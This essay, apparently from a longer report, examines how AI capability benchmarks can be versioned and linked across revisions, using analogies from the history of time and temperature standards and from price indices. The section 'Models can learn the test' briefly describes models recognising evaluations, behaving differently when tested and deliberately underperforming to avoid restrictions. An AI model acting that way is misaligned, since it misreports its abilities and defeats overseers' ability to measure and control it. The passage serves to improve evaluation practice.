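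Running two references side by side should be easier for AI testers than it was for astronomers. Essen and Markowitz needed three years because each photograph of the Moon was imprecise, while a maintainer can run a stored model on both versions of a test as often as the budget allows. It is harder to find enough different models. Costa linked METR's two versions with seven models, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in the spacing of the scores (on a logarithmic scale). Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Maintainers could use fewer if they chose models from across the whole range of scores.

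Matching the new value to the old one is harder with test scores than with seconds. Ephemeris seconds convert to caesium cycles at the same ratio for a millisecond or a century. A test revision can move weak and strong models by different amounts, as METR's did, so matching the scores of one or two models doesn't guarantee a match for other models. The maintainer needs a conversion curve, with evidence for each part of it.

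Keeping the old reference in use raises fewer problems. Astronomers still needed ephemeris time for dates before the first caesium clock. An old test can still distinguish between small or old models that fail everything on the new one, as long as someone maintains the software it runs on.

### Is there one quantity to measure?

Astronomers had a strong reason to think that the Moon, Mercury and the Sun all showed the same time, because their equations of motion share one time variable. It was less certain that the caesium atom showed the same time too, and Markowitz was still testing this in 1988.

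No comparable theory connects two benchmarks. Nothing in computer science predicts that a model which solves 60% of a set of programming tasks must solve a certain share of a set of geometry problems. Epoch's equation gives each model a single capability value, but that value summarizes the scores without explaining them. Astronomers who found Mercury out of place knew that a clock, an observation or a theory was wrong, but a model can be good at programming and poor at reading images without anyone having made a mistake.

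The history of the thermometer offers the best reply to this objection, because people learned to measure temperature before they had a good theory of it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, explains the problem they faced. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water and still disagree in between.

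| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An experimenter who wants to find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature must already know the temperature, and that takes a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws of nature). In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around it by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

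In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that all thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers did not meet it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 354 °C and one made of another kind read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers that Regnault had filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C, so he used air for high temperatures.

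A maintainer could test a benchmark in the same way by writing two sets of questions to the same recipe and giving both to the same models. If the gaps between the models' scores differ from one set to the other, the recipe doesn't yet produce a consistent measurement. The FrontierMath problems that OpenAI can see and those that Epoch holds back are a rough example, but there are too few problems for a strict test.

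Such agreement still doesn't identify what a test measures. The NYU notes raise the possibility that several types of thermometer each pass Regnault's test but differ from one another. Mathematics tests could likewise agree among themselves, and so could programming tests, without the two groups agreeing. The problem is worst in ranges that no older instrument can measure. In the eighteenth century Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of pottery kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judged these as poorly established as Wedgwood's, with their main strength "in their agreement with each other". The hardest AI tests are in much the same position when only a few of the newest models can solve any of their problems.

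### Can a scale and its theory improve together?

Chang's answer to the circularity is a process he calls epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. The NYU notes illustrate this with an experiment in which Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own warmth affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that measured temperature and repeating the experiment. Each measurement depends on an earlier, less accurate one, but the error shrinks each time.

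The second developed in a similar way. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation to time the planets, used the planets to show that the rotation was irregular, and then used the Moon to calibrate an atomic clock. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2013) contrasts this view with an older one, conventionalism. Henri Poincaré, for example, thought that scientists call two durations equal out of a preference for simple descriptions, not because of a fact about nature. Tal replies that experiments limit the choice. Laboratories check whether different atomic clocks agree within their stated uncertainties, and a committee can't decide the result. He also points out that the designers of Coordinated Universal Time took great care to keep it compatible with earlier astronomical scales, which doesn't look like an arbitrary switch from one convention to another.

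So AI capability may still be measurable despite the lack of a theory in 2026. But iteration can fail. The NYU notes compare it to Newton's method for solving equations, which improves a first guess step by step but may never reach an answer if that guess is bad. Tal doubts that iteration will work for questionnaires on well-being and quality of life the way it did for physical quantities. What should count as well-being is partly an ethical question, and the answer can depend on who is asking and why.

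AI capability seems to fall between these cases. Whether a program runs is a question of fact, but how much programming should count towards "general capability", compared with translation or medical advice, depends partly on what people want from AI. Tal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Measurement in Science* discusses fuzzy, many-sided concepts, such as poverty, that Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call "Ballung" concepts (from a German word for a cluster). They argue that a single number can't represent such a concept without losing some of its meaning, and that people should use several measures, chosen for the purpose at hand.

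One option is to measure something narrower. "Finding and fixing reported faults in Python programs" is more plausibly a stable quantity than "intelligence", and if two tests of it disagreed, the disagreement would be informative. But forecasters and governments mostly want to know about AI in general, and they would have to combine the narrow measures themselves.

### Why a fixed model is not enough

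If an unchanged anchor model gets 60% on one version of a test and 50% on another, the tests or the conditions must differ. But running the same model on both versions can't show that they measure the same thing.

Consider some steel rods of equal thickness, each weighing 2 kilograms per metre. Someone measures their lengths, weighs them and finds a perfect rule.

| Rod | Length | Weight | Length according to the rule |
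|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1 m | 2 kg | 1 m |
| Steel | 2 m | 4 kg | 2 m |
| Steel | 3 m | 6 kg | 3 m |
| Aluminium | 3 m | about 2 kg | about 1 m |

The steel rods are ideal anchors because they never change and anybody can repeat the measurements. The rule also works for every other steel rod of that thickness, so scales are a good way to measure their length. The rule fails for aluminium because weight and length are different quantities, and measuring more steel rods would never have revealed the problem.

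AI models built in similar ways are like the steel rods. Newer models tend to be better at both programming and mathematics, so anchors from several years can produce an excellent rule for converting programming scores into mathematics scores. But if a company then trains a model mainly on programming, the rule will badly overestimate that model's mathematics score.

Costa gives a real example of how little a good link between tests can prove. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a later test with different questions, more answer options and more need for reasoning. Costa took the scores of six models on both tests, converted them to log-odds (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong), and fitted a line. The slope was 0.976, close to the 1 expected if MMLU-Pro were MMLU made harder by a constant amount. With plain percentages the slope was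 1.31, and with their logarithms it was 1.98, so the conclusion that the shift was constant depended on how Costa expressed the scores. The 95% interval for the log-odds slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16, which leaves room for substantial changes in the spacing between models. The two tests also require different skills, whatever the slope.

Zhu and colleagues add that anchors can link two versions of a test only if both versions evaluate the same kind of thing. They compare a model in a standard harness to an engine on a test bench, and a complete agent to a Formula 1 car on a track. Using the same engine in both settings doesn't make lap times a measure of the engine, because lap times also depend on the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

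Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a good fit between a statistical model and people's answers doesn't determine what a questionnaire measures. Likewise, a good fit doesn't determine what Epoch's capability equation measures. To find out what a test measures, psychologists check whether different tests of the same ability agree, and whether they agree more with one another than with tests of other abilities.

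Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks don't settle the matter, because Epoch gives two conflicting accounts of them. In its summary, benchmarks in the same category correlate more strongly than those in different categories, as they should. In its description of the analysis, the two figures are swapped. If the description is right, two mathematics tests typically correlate less than a mathematics test and a programming test do, which would suggest that the categories don't group similar benchmarks well.

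Epoch also warns that differences in the models' ages inflate some of these correlations more than others. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

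Experiments would be better evidence. If two tests measure the same ability, a change that improves a model's score on one should usually improve its score on the other. Testers can run such experiments far more easily on AI models than on people, since they can rerun the same model with less time to reason or without a tool. For example, changing GPT-6 Astra's effort setting on ARC-AGI-3 changed its score far more in the standard harness than in the Provider Adapter. The two set-ups may measure different mixtures of abilities, although scores in the Provider Adapter were so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

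Researchers have begun to pay more attention to construct validity. Costa cites a 2025 position paper in which Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks should prioritize it. Costa also cites audits showing that faulty questions or irrelevant wording can change a score when the ability being measured hasn't changed. Costa recommends that evaluators state beforehand which ability they mean to measure, use more than one test of it, and examine individual failures. OpenAI's engineers examined individual failures on SWE-bench Verified and found that passing some of its tests depended more on knowing a particular fix than on programming skill.

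### Models can learn the test

Millions of devices depend on the same caesium transition, but using it as a standard doesn't change it, and no company can alter its atoms to gain an advantage. This stability doesn't carry over to AI benchmarks, because a published test enters training data and becomes easier for later models, which makes it a worse reference.

The prototype kilogram is a closer parallel than caesium here, because BIPM wore down its working standards through use and found the error by checking them against the prototype. A benchmark maintainer can publish some questions and keep others private. If models' scores on the public questions gradually rise above their scores on private ones of equal difficulty, the public set has probably leaked into training data.

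Private questions have drawbacks, though. To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, the maintainer must send the questions to the company and trust it not to keep them. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see, and FrontierMath shows how many mistakes can go unnoticed. Models can also saturate a private set without having seen it, and it then no longer measures their progress.

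If anchor models were trained on part of an old test, that contamination can distort the link to a new one. Suppose the anchors score 60% on the old test but would have scored 50% without the contamination. They score 40% on the new test, which was published after their training. The new test then appears 20 points harder than the old one, when it is really 10 points harder. A later model that scores 70% on the new test gets a converted score of 90% on the old scale, instead of 80%. Its 30-point lead over the anchors is still correct, but its lead over even older models that weren't trained on the old test is 10 points too large.

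Models can also detect that they are being tested, even when the questions are new to them. The written reasoning of some recent models includes statements that a task looks like an evaluation. This matters most for tests of behaviour, since a model may act more carefully when a task looks like a test, but it can also affect capability scores. A model might look for the answer an examiner would expect, or deliberately underperform if it has learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions.

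By Denny Borsboom's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results. If two equally able models get different scores because one of them detected the test, something other than ability caused the difference, so the test doesn't meet this condition.

Keeping questions private doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because the questions still look like test questions. Anchor models don't solve this either. An old model's ability to recognise tests is fixed, so its results can't be used to tell how a newer model that is more likely to recognise a test behaves. Maintainers could take tasks from ordinary use and compare a model's results with and without a notice that it is being tested. If the notice makes no difference, that is only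 weak evidence that recognition doesn't affect the results, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

### Seconds add up and scores do not

If two kettles each take 180 seconds to boil, boiling one after the other takes 360 seconds. Tal explains that lengths, weights and durations can all be combined in this way, which is why sums and ratios of their values have meaning. Geologists can rank minerals by hardness, because a harder mineral scratches a softer one, but there is no way to put two minerals together and get the sum of their hardnesses.

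Two models with a capability of 1 can't be combined into a model with a capability of 2. This holds even for METR's time horizons, which are stated in minutes and hours. Those units measure the lengths of tasks, which do add up, but a horizon twice as long doesn't mean twice as much ability. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks half the time, so if its failures are independent, it will complete two separate one-hour tasks in a row only a quarter of the time.

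A scale can still be useful if only the differences on it mean something, as with degrees Celsius. Psychometricians try to achieve this with the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope. For two AI models A and B with success rates $P_A$ and $P_B$, it implies

$$\ln\frac{P_B}{1-P_B} - \ln\frac{P_A}{1-P_A} = C_B - C_A,$$

whatever the difficulty of the test. If A gets 50% and B gets 80% on an easy test, then on a harder test where A gets 20%, B should get 50%. B's odds of success are four times A's in both cases. This is a prediction that can fail, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh use such predictions to answer the psychologist Joel Michell, who objects that psychometricians assume their attributes are quantities without testing it.

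AI benchmarks fail the strict version, so Epoch's equation gives each one its own slope. The resulting scale may fit the scores well, but the distance between two models then depends more on the equation and the choice of tests.

Every test also works only over a limited range of ability, while the definition of the second applies to any duration. This difference is smaller than it looks, because no single clock measures both the flight of a light pulse and the age of a rock. Physicists use different instruments for each and connect them through overlapping ranges or through theory. AI testers also have tests with overlapping ranges, but they have no theory that connects the tests.

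### Who decides?

An international committee and a General Conference of governments could replace the definition of the second for everybody. Benchmarks belong to research groups, companies and universities, and nobody can require them to use the same version or announce a change on the same day. According to the NYU notes, Edmond Halley complained in 1693 of a similar problem with thermometers, whose makers marked them by "Standards kept by each particular Workman", without reference to one another.

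Benchmark owners can improve on this without a treaty. Each maintainer already has full control of one test and can number its versions, and Epoch has the same control of its index. Other testers may adopt a method because it is useful, as laboratories adopted the 1958 caesium frequency nine years before it became official.

The more serious difference is who can do the measuring. One body defined the second, but any well-equipped laboratory could build a caesium clock and check it against the others. Many bodies define AI benchmarks, but often only one may be able to carry out each measurement properly. In the record Costa assembled for an audit of AI forecasting, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR. That share partly reflects how Costa chose the record, but repeated results from one group aren't independent confirmation.

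This conflicts with the remedy for contamination, because hiding the questions to keep them out of training data also prevents other groups from repeating the measurement. A maintainer could give the questions to two or three independent testers, or publish the recipe so that others can write parallel sets. Parallel sets would also provide Regnault's test. Both options are expensive, and each additional group that holds the questions could leak them.

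### Is the temperature scale a better precedent?

For a single skill, such as mathematics, the official temperature scale is in some ways a closer model than the second, because metrologists built it for a quantity that no single instrument can measure across its full range. BIPM's *The International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90)* (1989) assigns exact temperatures to a series of fixed points, such as the freezing points of zinc (419.527 °C) and silver (961.78 °C), and prescribes how to measure the temperatures in between.

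| Range | Method |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 5 K | Pressure of helium vapour |
| 3 to 24.6 K | Helium gas thermometer |
| 13.8 K to 961.78 °C | Electrical resistance of platinum |
| Above 961.78 °C | Brightness of the radiation from a hot body |

The temperature scale's ranges overlap, and the different definitions that apply in an overlap have equal status. In the most precise work, they can give slightly different values for the same temperature. BIPM accepts this because the differences rarely matter and a stricter scale would be more complicated. AI testers could likewise use easy, medium and hard mathematics tests that overlap enough for some models to get useful scores on two of them.

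The 1990 scale replaced one from 1968 because the old scale didn't match thermodynamic temperature well enough and laboratories had trouble reproducing it, especially between about 630 and 1,064 °C (Mangum, 1990, *Special Report on the International Temperature Scale of 1990*). In that range, the old scale relied on a thermocouple, a pair of joined metal wires that produce a voltage when heated. The new scale uses platinum thermometers and radiation instead.

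BIPM published the differences between the two scales, so anyone could convert an old reading. The table lists some of these differences, using the signs in the version printed by NIST (formerly NBS).

| Temperature on the 1990 scale | 1990 value minus 1968 value |
|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.000 |
| 100 °C | −0.026 |
| 400 °C | −0.048 |
| 630 °C | −0.125 |
| 770 °C | +0.36 |
| 900 °C | −0.01 |
| 1,000 °C | −0.19 |
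| 2,000 °C | −0.72 |

No single correction would have worked, because the difference changes sign twice between 630 and 900 °C and has a kink at 630.6 °C, where the instrument changed from the platinum thermometer to the thermocouple. A long series of AI scores probably has its worst errors in similar places, where one test replaces another.

The institute also warned laboratories about a mistake that is easy to make with benchmark scores too. Suppose a laboratory kept an electrical standard in a bath at 30.000 °C on the old scale. The same bath is at 29.993 °C on the new scale. If the staff heated the bath to 30.000 °C on the new scale, they would probably alter the standard. Similarly, if a company plans to add safeguards once models reach 80% on a test, it must convert that threshold when the test changes, or the safeguards will start at a different level of ability.

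BIPM also distinguishes amending a temperature scale from revising it. It counts the 1960 rewrite of the 1948 scale as an amendment, because no temperature values changed. The scales of 1968 and 1990 did change the values, so they were revisions. By that standard, Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath were a revision, because they changed the scores.

An important weakness of the precedent is that AI testers have no target outside their tests. The designers of the 1990 temperature scale were trying to match thermodynamic temperature, which physicists can define without mentioning any particular thermometer and can measure, with difficulty, in other ways. Those measurements showed that the 1968 scale was wrong. The temperature scale's fixed points are also better than anything in AI. A laboratory can freeze pure zinc at any time and get the same temperature. The nearest equivalent in AI is a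 model with downloadable weights, which anyone can run again, though different software may produce slightly different answers. A model is also a fixed point only for the skills it has, whereas zinc's freezing point doesn't depend on the kind of thermometer used.

### Is general capability more like the price level?

An index that combines many skills is more like a consumer price index than the second. Statisticians want a useful average of the prices of things like bread, rent and telephones, and they have to maintain it as products appear and disappear. They don't expect those prices to reflect one underlying quantity.

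Their method is chain-linking. Suppose that a basket of goods costs 200 euros in 2020 and 220 in 2023, so the index rises from 100 to 110. In 2023 the statisticians switch to a newer basket, which costs 330 euros that year and 363 in 2026. They multiply the two changes:

$$100 \times \frac{220}{200} \times \frac{363}{330} = 121.$$

The statisticians price both baskets in 2023, so that year is an overlap period. The baskets don't have to contain the same goods or cost the same. The index shows only that the prices of what people were buying rose by 10% in each period. Maintainers of an AI index could likewise report only how performance changed on the tasks people cared about in each period, without having to show that a test from 2020 and one from 2026 measure the same ability.

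Chaining can go wrong even when every price is correct. Suppose that coffee and tea both cost 1 euro a packet, and a shopper buys ten packets of each. Coffee then goes on sale for 50 cents, and the shopper buys thirty packets of coffee and ten of tea. Finally, coffee goes back to 1 euro. If statisticians use the latest purchases as the basket for each step, the index becomes

$$100 \times \frac{10 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 1}{10 \times 1 + 10 \times 1} \times \frac{30 \times 1 + 10 \times 1}{30 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 1} = 100 \times 0.75 \times 1.6 = 120.$$

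Both prices are back where they started, but the index has risen by 20%. Economists call this chain drift. It occurs because the basket changed in response to the prices.

AI benchmarks could drift in a similar way, since people tend to introduce a test when models do badly on it, and companies then work on the skill it measures. Suppose models gain 20 points in programming one year and none in mathematics, and the next year the reverse. An index that always follows the newest and most popular test could track programming in the first year and mathematics in the second, and would then show a gain of 40 points, although neither skill improved by more than 20.

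Averaging over many tests doesn't necessarily help. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Jevons used the prices of many goods to measure changes in the value of gold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed that the separate causes affecting each price were independent and would cancel out in the average. An AI index that averages benchmark scores needs the same assumption about each benchmark's peculiarities, and contamination violates it by pushing most scores in the same direction.

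Price statisticians also have two advantages over AI testers. Every price is in the same currency, so a 10% rise means the same for bread as for rent, while 10 points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than 10 on another. Household spending also gives them a reasonable way to weight the prices. AI testers could weight tasks by how much people use AI for them, but the index would measure usefulness more than ability, and could rise or fall because people's habits had changed.

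## What would a versioning procedure modelled on the second look like?

A benchmark maintainer could follow the metrologists by working through the eight steps below. AI testers already practise parts of most of them. The last column lists proposals that no published policy seems to include.

| Step | Existing practice in AI testing | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the test measures | Some maintainers do this loosely | A written definition that later versions must keep |
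| 2. Freeze and number the tasks, grader and harness | Public test libraries number their versions | A number for the analysis code as well |
| 3. Keep anchor models that can still run | Maintainers rerun whatever is still available | A standing panel, chosen in advance |
| 4. Set criteria for replacing a version | A few narrow rules exist | Criteria for the whole benchmark |
| 5. Run both versions side by side | Some maintainers test a few models | Every anchor takes both versions before release |
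| 6. Publish the conversion | Rare | The maintainer also publishes its error and valid range |
| 7. Keep old scores under the old label | Common | None |
| 8. Declare a break if no conversion is defensible | Some owners list incompatible versions | Rules fixed before anyone sees the results |

### Defining and numbering a test

The definition for a programming test might be "fixing bugs that users have reported in open-source Python projects, without internet access, as judged by tests that accept any correct fix". Anyone who adds tasks later can check them against this definition. METR enlarged its suite without rigid selection criteria, and thinks this is why the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

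Version numbering is more developed. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets the numbering rules for a public library of more than 200 AI tests. Each test has a label such as 3-A. Contributors raise the number whenever a change could affect scores, such as a bug fix, a new prompt or a different dataset. They change the letter when users have to start the test with a different command but scores aren't affected. They must also record every new version in a public log.

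The library's guide, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, explains what users should do when the version number changes. In February 2026 the engineering test MLE-Bench went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because its maintainers had raised a time limit to six minutes. In an example with made-up scores, GPT-4o gets 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 gets 95.5% on version 4, an apparent lead of 4.6 points. Running GPT-4o on version 4 as well raises its score to 92.0% and cuts the lead to 3.5 points. The user can instead run GPT-5 on version 3, which is the only option if GPT-4o is no longer available. In that case, every later model has to be run on version 3 too. The guide doesn't include a way to convert scores between versions, and the version label doesn't show the size of a change, since correcting one answer and replacing the whole dataset both raise the number by one.

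MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computers train and run AI models, has stricter rules. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare results only between versions that MLCommons, the industry association that owns MLPerf, considers compatible. Anyone who publishes a result must name the version. Offenders have three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can bar them from submitting further results. MLCommons can enforce these rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark and companies want their results verified. The owner of a capability benchmark could adopt similar rules, although it would have less power over journalists and bloggers than over companies that need its approval.

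Version numbers should also change when the analysis changes. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons, but the series is still called Time Horizon 1.1. Two people quoting a version 1.1 figure for the same model may therefore give different numbers, depending on when they looked it up.

### Keeping the anchor models

Companies withdraw the models that an overlap study needs. According to the policies compiled in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. All requests to a model fail after its shutdown date.

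Maintainers who wait for a retirement notice will probably be too late to run the old model on a new version of the benchmark. Kim studied software projects that depended on retired models and estimated that 82% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown. Most of those projects had to change only a few lines of code, while a benchmark revision can take months. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but only with the old testing software, so their estimates don't fully belong to either version.

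The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem with its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025. According to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), GPT-5 is due to retire in December 2026. The scale keeps its origin and unit because Epoch has both models' scores on older tests. But once outsiders can't run either model, they can't collect new data to correct a misplaced anchor. The ephemeris second had a similar weakness, since nobody could go back to 1900 and measure it.

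Storing a model is much cheaper than offering it to the public. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of public access and lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models. A company could keep its retired models in storage and run them for benchmark maintainers when a new version of a benchmark comes out. BIPM similarly kept the prototype kilogram in a safe and took it out only for occasional comparisons. No company seems to have offered this, and maintainers would have to trust the company to run the model as before.

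Open-weight models are the safer choice, because anyone can keep a copy. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) suggests including them for comparison when a study relies on commercial models. But maintainers need to store the weights and the software themselves. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that an online service dropped four of a study's eight models a month after the measurements. One was Gemma 3 12B, the anchor for part of the study. Google has published that model's weights, so somebody could still run it.

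A panel of open-weight anchors would usually not cover the top of the capability range on the day of a revision, because the strongest open-weight models trail the best commercial ones. The blogger datamager, who built a capability index from published scores, found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5's release. Maintainers could publish a conversion for the range the anchors cover and extend it as open-weight models catch up. Physicists in the 1950s similarly had to wait two or three years for the astronomers' corrections.

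Few maintainers have such a panel. METR measured several open-weight models, including ones from DeepSeek and Qwen, on version 1.0 of its time horizon. In August 2026, Costa found version 1.1 results for 26 commercial models but none of the 35 open-weight models in the audit. Costa recommends that testers regularly rerun a fixed panel of open-weight models.

### When is a new version ready?

Metrologists drew up criteria for a new definition of the second years before choosing one. The closest equivalent in AI testing covers a single component, the AI judge that *ROSE* (2026) describes for grading database queries. Its maintainers replace the model behind the judge only if a candidate does better on all four of their measures of agreement with experts. This rule is easy to check, but it sets no minimum margin, so a candidate could pass by chance. Every score is labelled with the name and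 month of the judge that produced it.

A whole benchmark needs more criteria. The thresholds below are only suggestions, and each maintainer would have to adapt them.

| Criterion | Possible threshold |
|---|---|
| Sound tasks | Independent experts find no fatal error in 100 randomly chosen tasks |
| Room for improvement | The best current model scores below 50% |
| Repeatability | Two full runs of the same model differ by less than 2 points |
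| Enough anchors | At least ten, from several companies, spread over the range of scores |

Even a perfect result on the first criterion would not rule out faulty tasks. If 3% of a large set of tasks were faulty, experts would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 100. The check would still easily have shown that the first version of FrontierMath had many errors.

Maintainers should publish the candidates that came close to a threshold as well as the threshold itself. Zhu did this when choosing benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. A benchmark needed at least ten scored models on each side of July 2024, and five candidates were within one model of that threshold. Readers can see that a slightly different threshold would have changed the selection.

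Metrologists can postpone a new second because the old one still works, but AI testers have less time. METR's enlarged suite was nearly saturated within a month of its release. Testers therefore have to start on a replacement while the current version still seems useful. datamager estimates when the best models will pass 90% on each test and suggests replacing any test likely to reach that point within six months.

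### An overlap study with five models

When the same anchors are tested on both versions, Zhu and colleagues advise comparing each model's results on the same task in both versions where possible, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't blur the comparison. METR did this when it changed its testing software. Across five models, 51 tasks had higher scores in the old software and 31 in the new, but only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own.

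In the following invented example, a maintainer has repaired 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and run five anchor models on both versions.

| Anchor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 27% | +5 |
| B | 34% | 41% | +7 |
| C | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| D | 58% | 65% | +7 |
| E | 66% | 72% | +6 |

The average difference is 6.0 points. The individual differences deviate from it by −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, so their standard deviation $s$ and the standard error of the average are

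$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1+1+1+1+0}{5-1}} = 1.0, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.45 \ \text{points}.$$

The maintainer converts a version 2 score to version 1 by subtracting 6.0 points. With only five anchors, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of that estimate, so the true average shift is probably between 4.8 and 7.2 points.

A converted score for a single model is less certain than the average, because models differ in how much the revision helps them. Its standard error is $s\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or 1.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3 points on either side. A new model that gets 60% on version 2 would probably have scored between 51% and 57% on version 1. Maintainers should publish this wider interval, because most people will use the rule to convert one model's score.

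The maintainer should also check whether the shift grows with the score. A line fitted to these five differences rises by 0.02 points for each point on version 1, with a standard error of 0.03. This is no sign of a trend, but the data don't exclude one that would make the shift 5 points larger for anchor E than for anchor A. More anchors, particularly at both ends of the range, would give a more precise estimate of the slope.

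Some maintainers report only a correlation between old and new scores. *MMBench-Live* (2026), for instance, uses such correlations to argue that a regularly updated image benchmark has stayed consistent. In the example, the correlation is 0.999, but it would be the same if every version 2 score were halved. A correlation shows only whether the models keep their order and relative spacing, so it can't replace a conversion.

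### A model beyond the anchors

A new model, F, scores 96% on version 2. Subtracting 6 points converts this to 90% on version 1. But the maintainer could equally well have measured the shift in log-odds. The anchors gained 0.27 on average on that scale, and subtracting this gives different converted scores.

| Version 2 score | Version 1 score, subtracting points | Version 1 score, subtracting log-odds |
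|---|---|---|
| 27% | 21% | 22% |
| 50% | 44% | 43% |
| 72% | 66% | 66% |
| 96% | 90% | 95% |

The two rules agree to within about a point for all the anchors, but for F one predicts twice as many failures on version 1 as the other. The anchors provide no basis for choosing between them at F's level. The maintainer should therefore limit the conversion to version 2 scores from 27% to 72% and leave F's score unconverted. METR similarly warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

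If version 1 still runs, the simplest solution is to test F on it directly. That also makes F a sixth anchor and extends the valid range, though F's score may be too close to the maximum to be informative. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes another approach. When a model is too strong for a set of anchor tasks, the method generates harder tasks that the model passes about half the time, then uses a panel of other models to place these tasks on the old scale. This should work as long as some of the panel can solve the new tasks; if they all fail, the results show only that the tasks are hard.

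### When to declare a break

The average shift can be the same even when no conversion is possible. If the five differences had been −4, +16, −2, +15 and +5, the average would still be 6.0 points, but the interval for a single converted score would be ±28 points. B would also have overtaken C, and D would have overtaken E. If B and D came from the same company, the likely explanation would be that the revision suits that company's models.

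Zhu and colleagues don't set an exact limit for treating versions as separate regimes. A maintainer could declare a break if any of the following is true:

- The new tasks no longer fit the written definition.
- One version tests models in a standard harness and the other tests complete agents.
- The interval for one converted score is wider than the differences people want to measure.
- Models from different companies need clearly different conversions.
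- Too few anchors can still run to check any of this.

Switching between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would count as a break, because it changed GPT-6 Astra's score by very different amounts at different effort settings. METR's two versions are a borderline case, because Costa's conversion is based on so few models.

Maintainers should settle these rules before the overlap study, because an unbroken line looks better on a chart and they will be tempted to find a conversion that preserves it. After a break, they can publish the two series on separate charts. Readers won't be able to calculate a single growth rate across both versions, but they can still compare models tested on the same version.

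### Anchoring on tasks instead

Examination boards usually link tests by repeating some questions, and AI testers can do the same. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues choose up to about 100 representative questions from each dataset, estimate their difficulty once and then keep those values fixed. When a new dataset arrives, a group of reference models answers it, and the fixed questions are used to place it on the old scale without rerunning the other models already tested.

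In experiments with about 400 models, this method predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points. It needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on one collection of tests, but only 25 on another. A representative spread of questions worked much better than the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. But Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, so they did not test what happens when later models have trained on the fixed questions.

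The alternative is to keep old models' scores fixed and estimate each new test's difficulty from how those models do on it. datamager chose this method because Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, keeps adding harder tests to its index. The index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the models had improved. With datamager's method, adding a test never changes old scores, but that is by design and does not show that the old scores were right.

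| | Fixed tasks | Fixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Current models answer old questions | Old models answer new questions |
| Main threat | Questions leak or become too easy | Companies withdraw the models |
| Typical weakness | Newer models look too good | The strongest models are out of range |

Whether a new version of a benchmark can be linked to the old one often depends on how many models have taken both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions through common models and has at least 3,467 of them for each benchmark. Someone who runs an expensive test of agents may have only a dozen.

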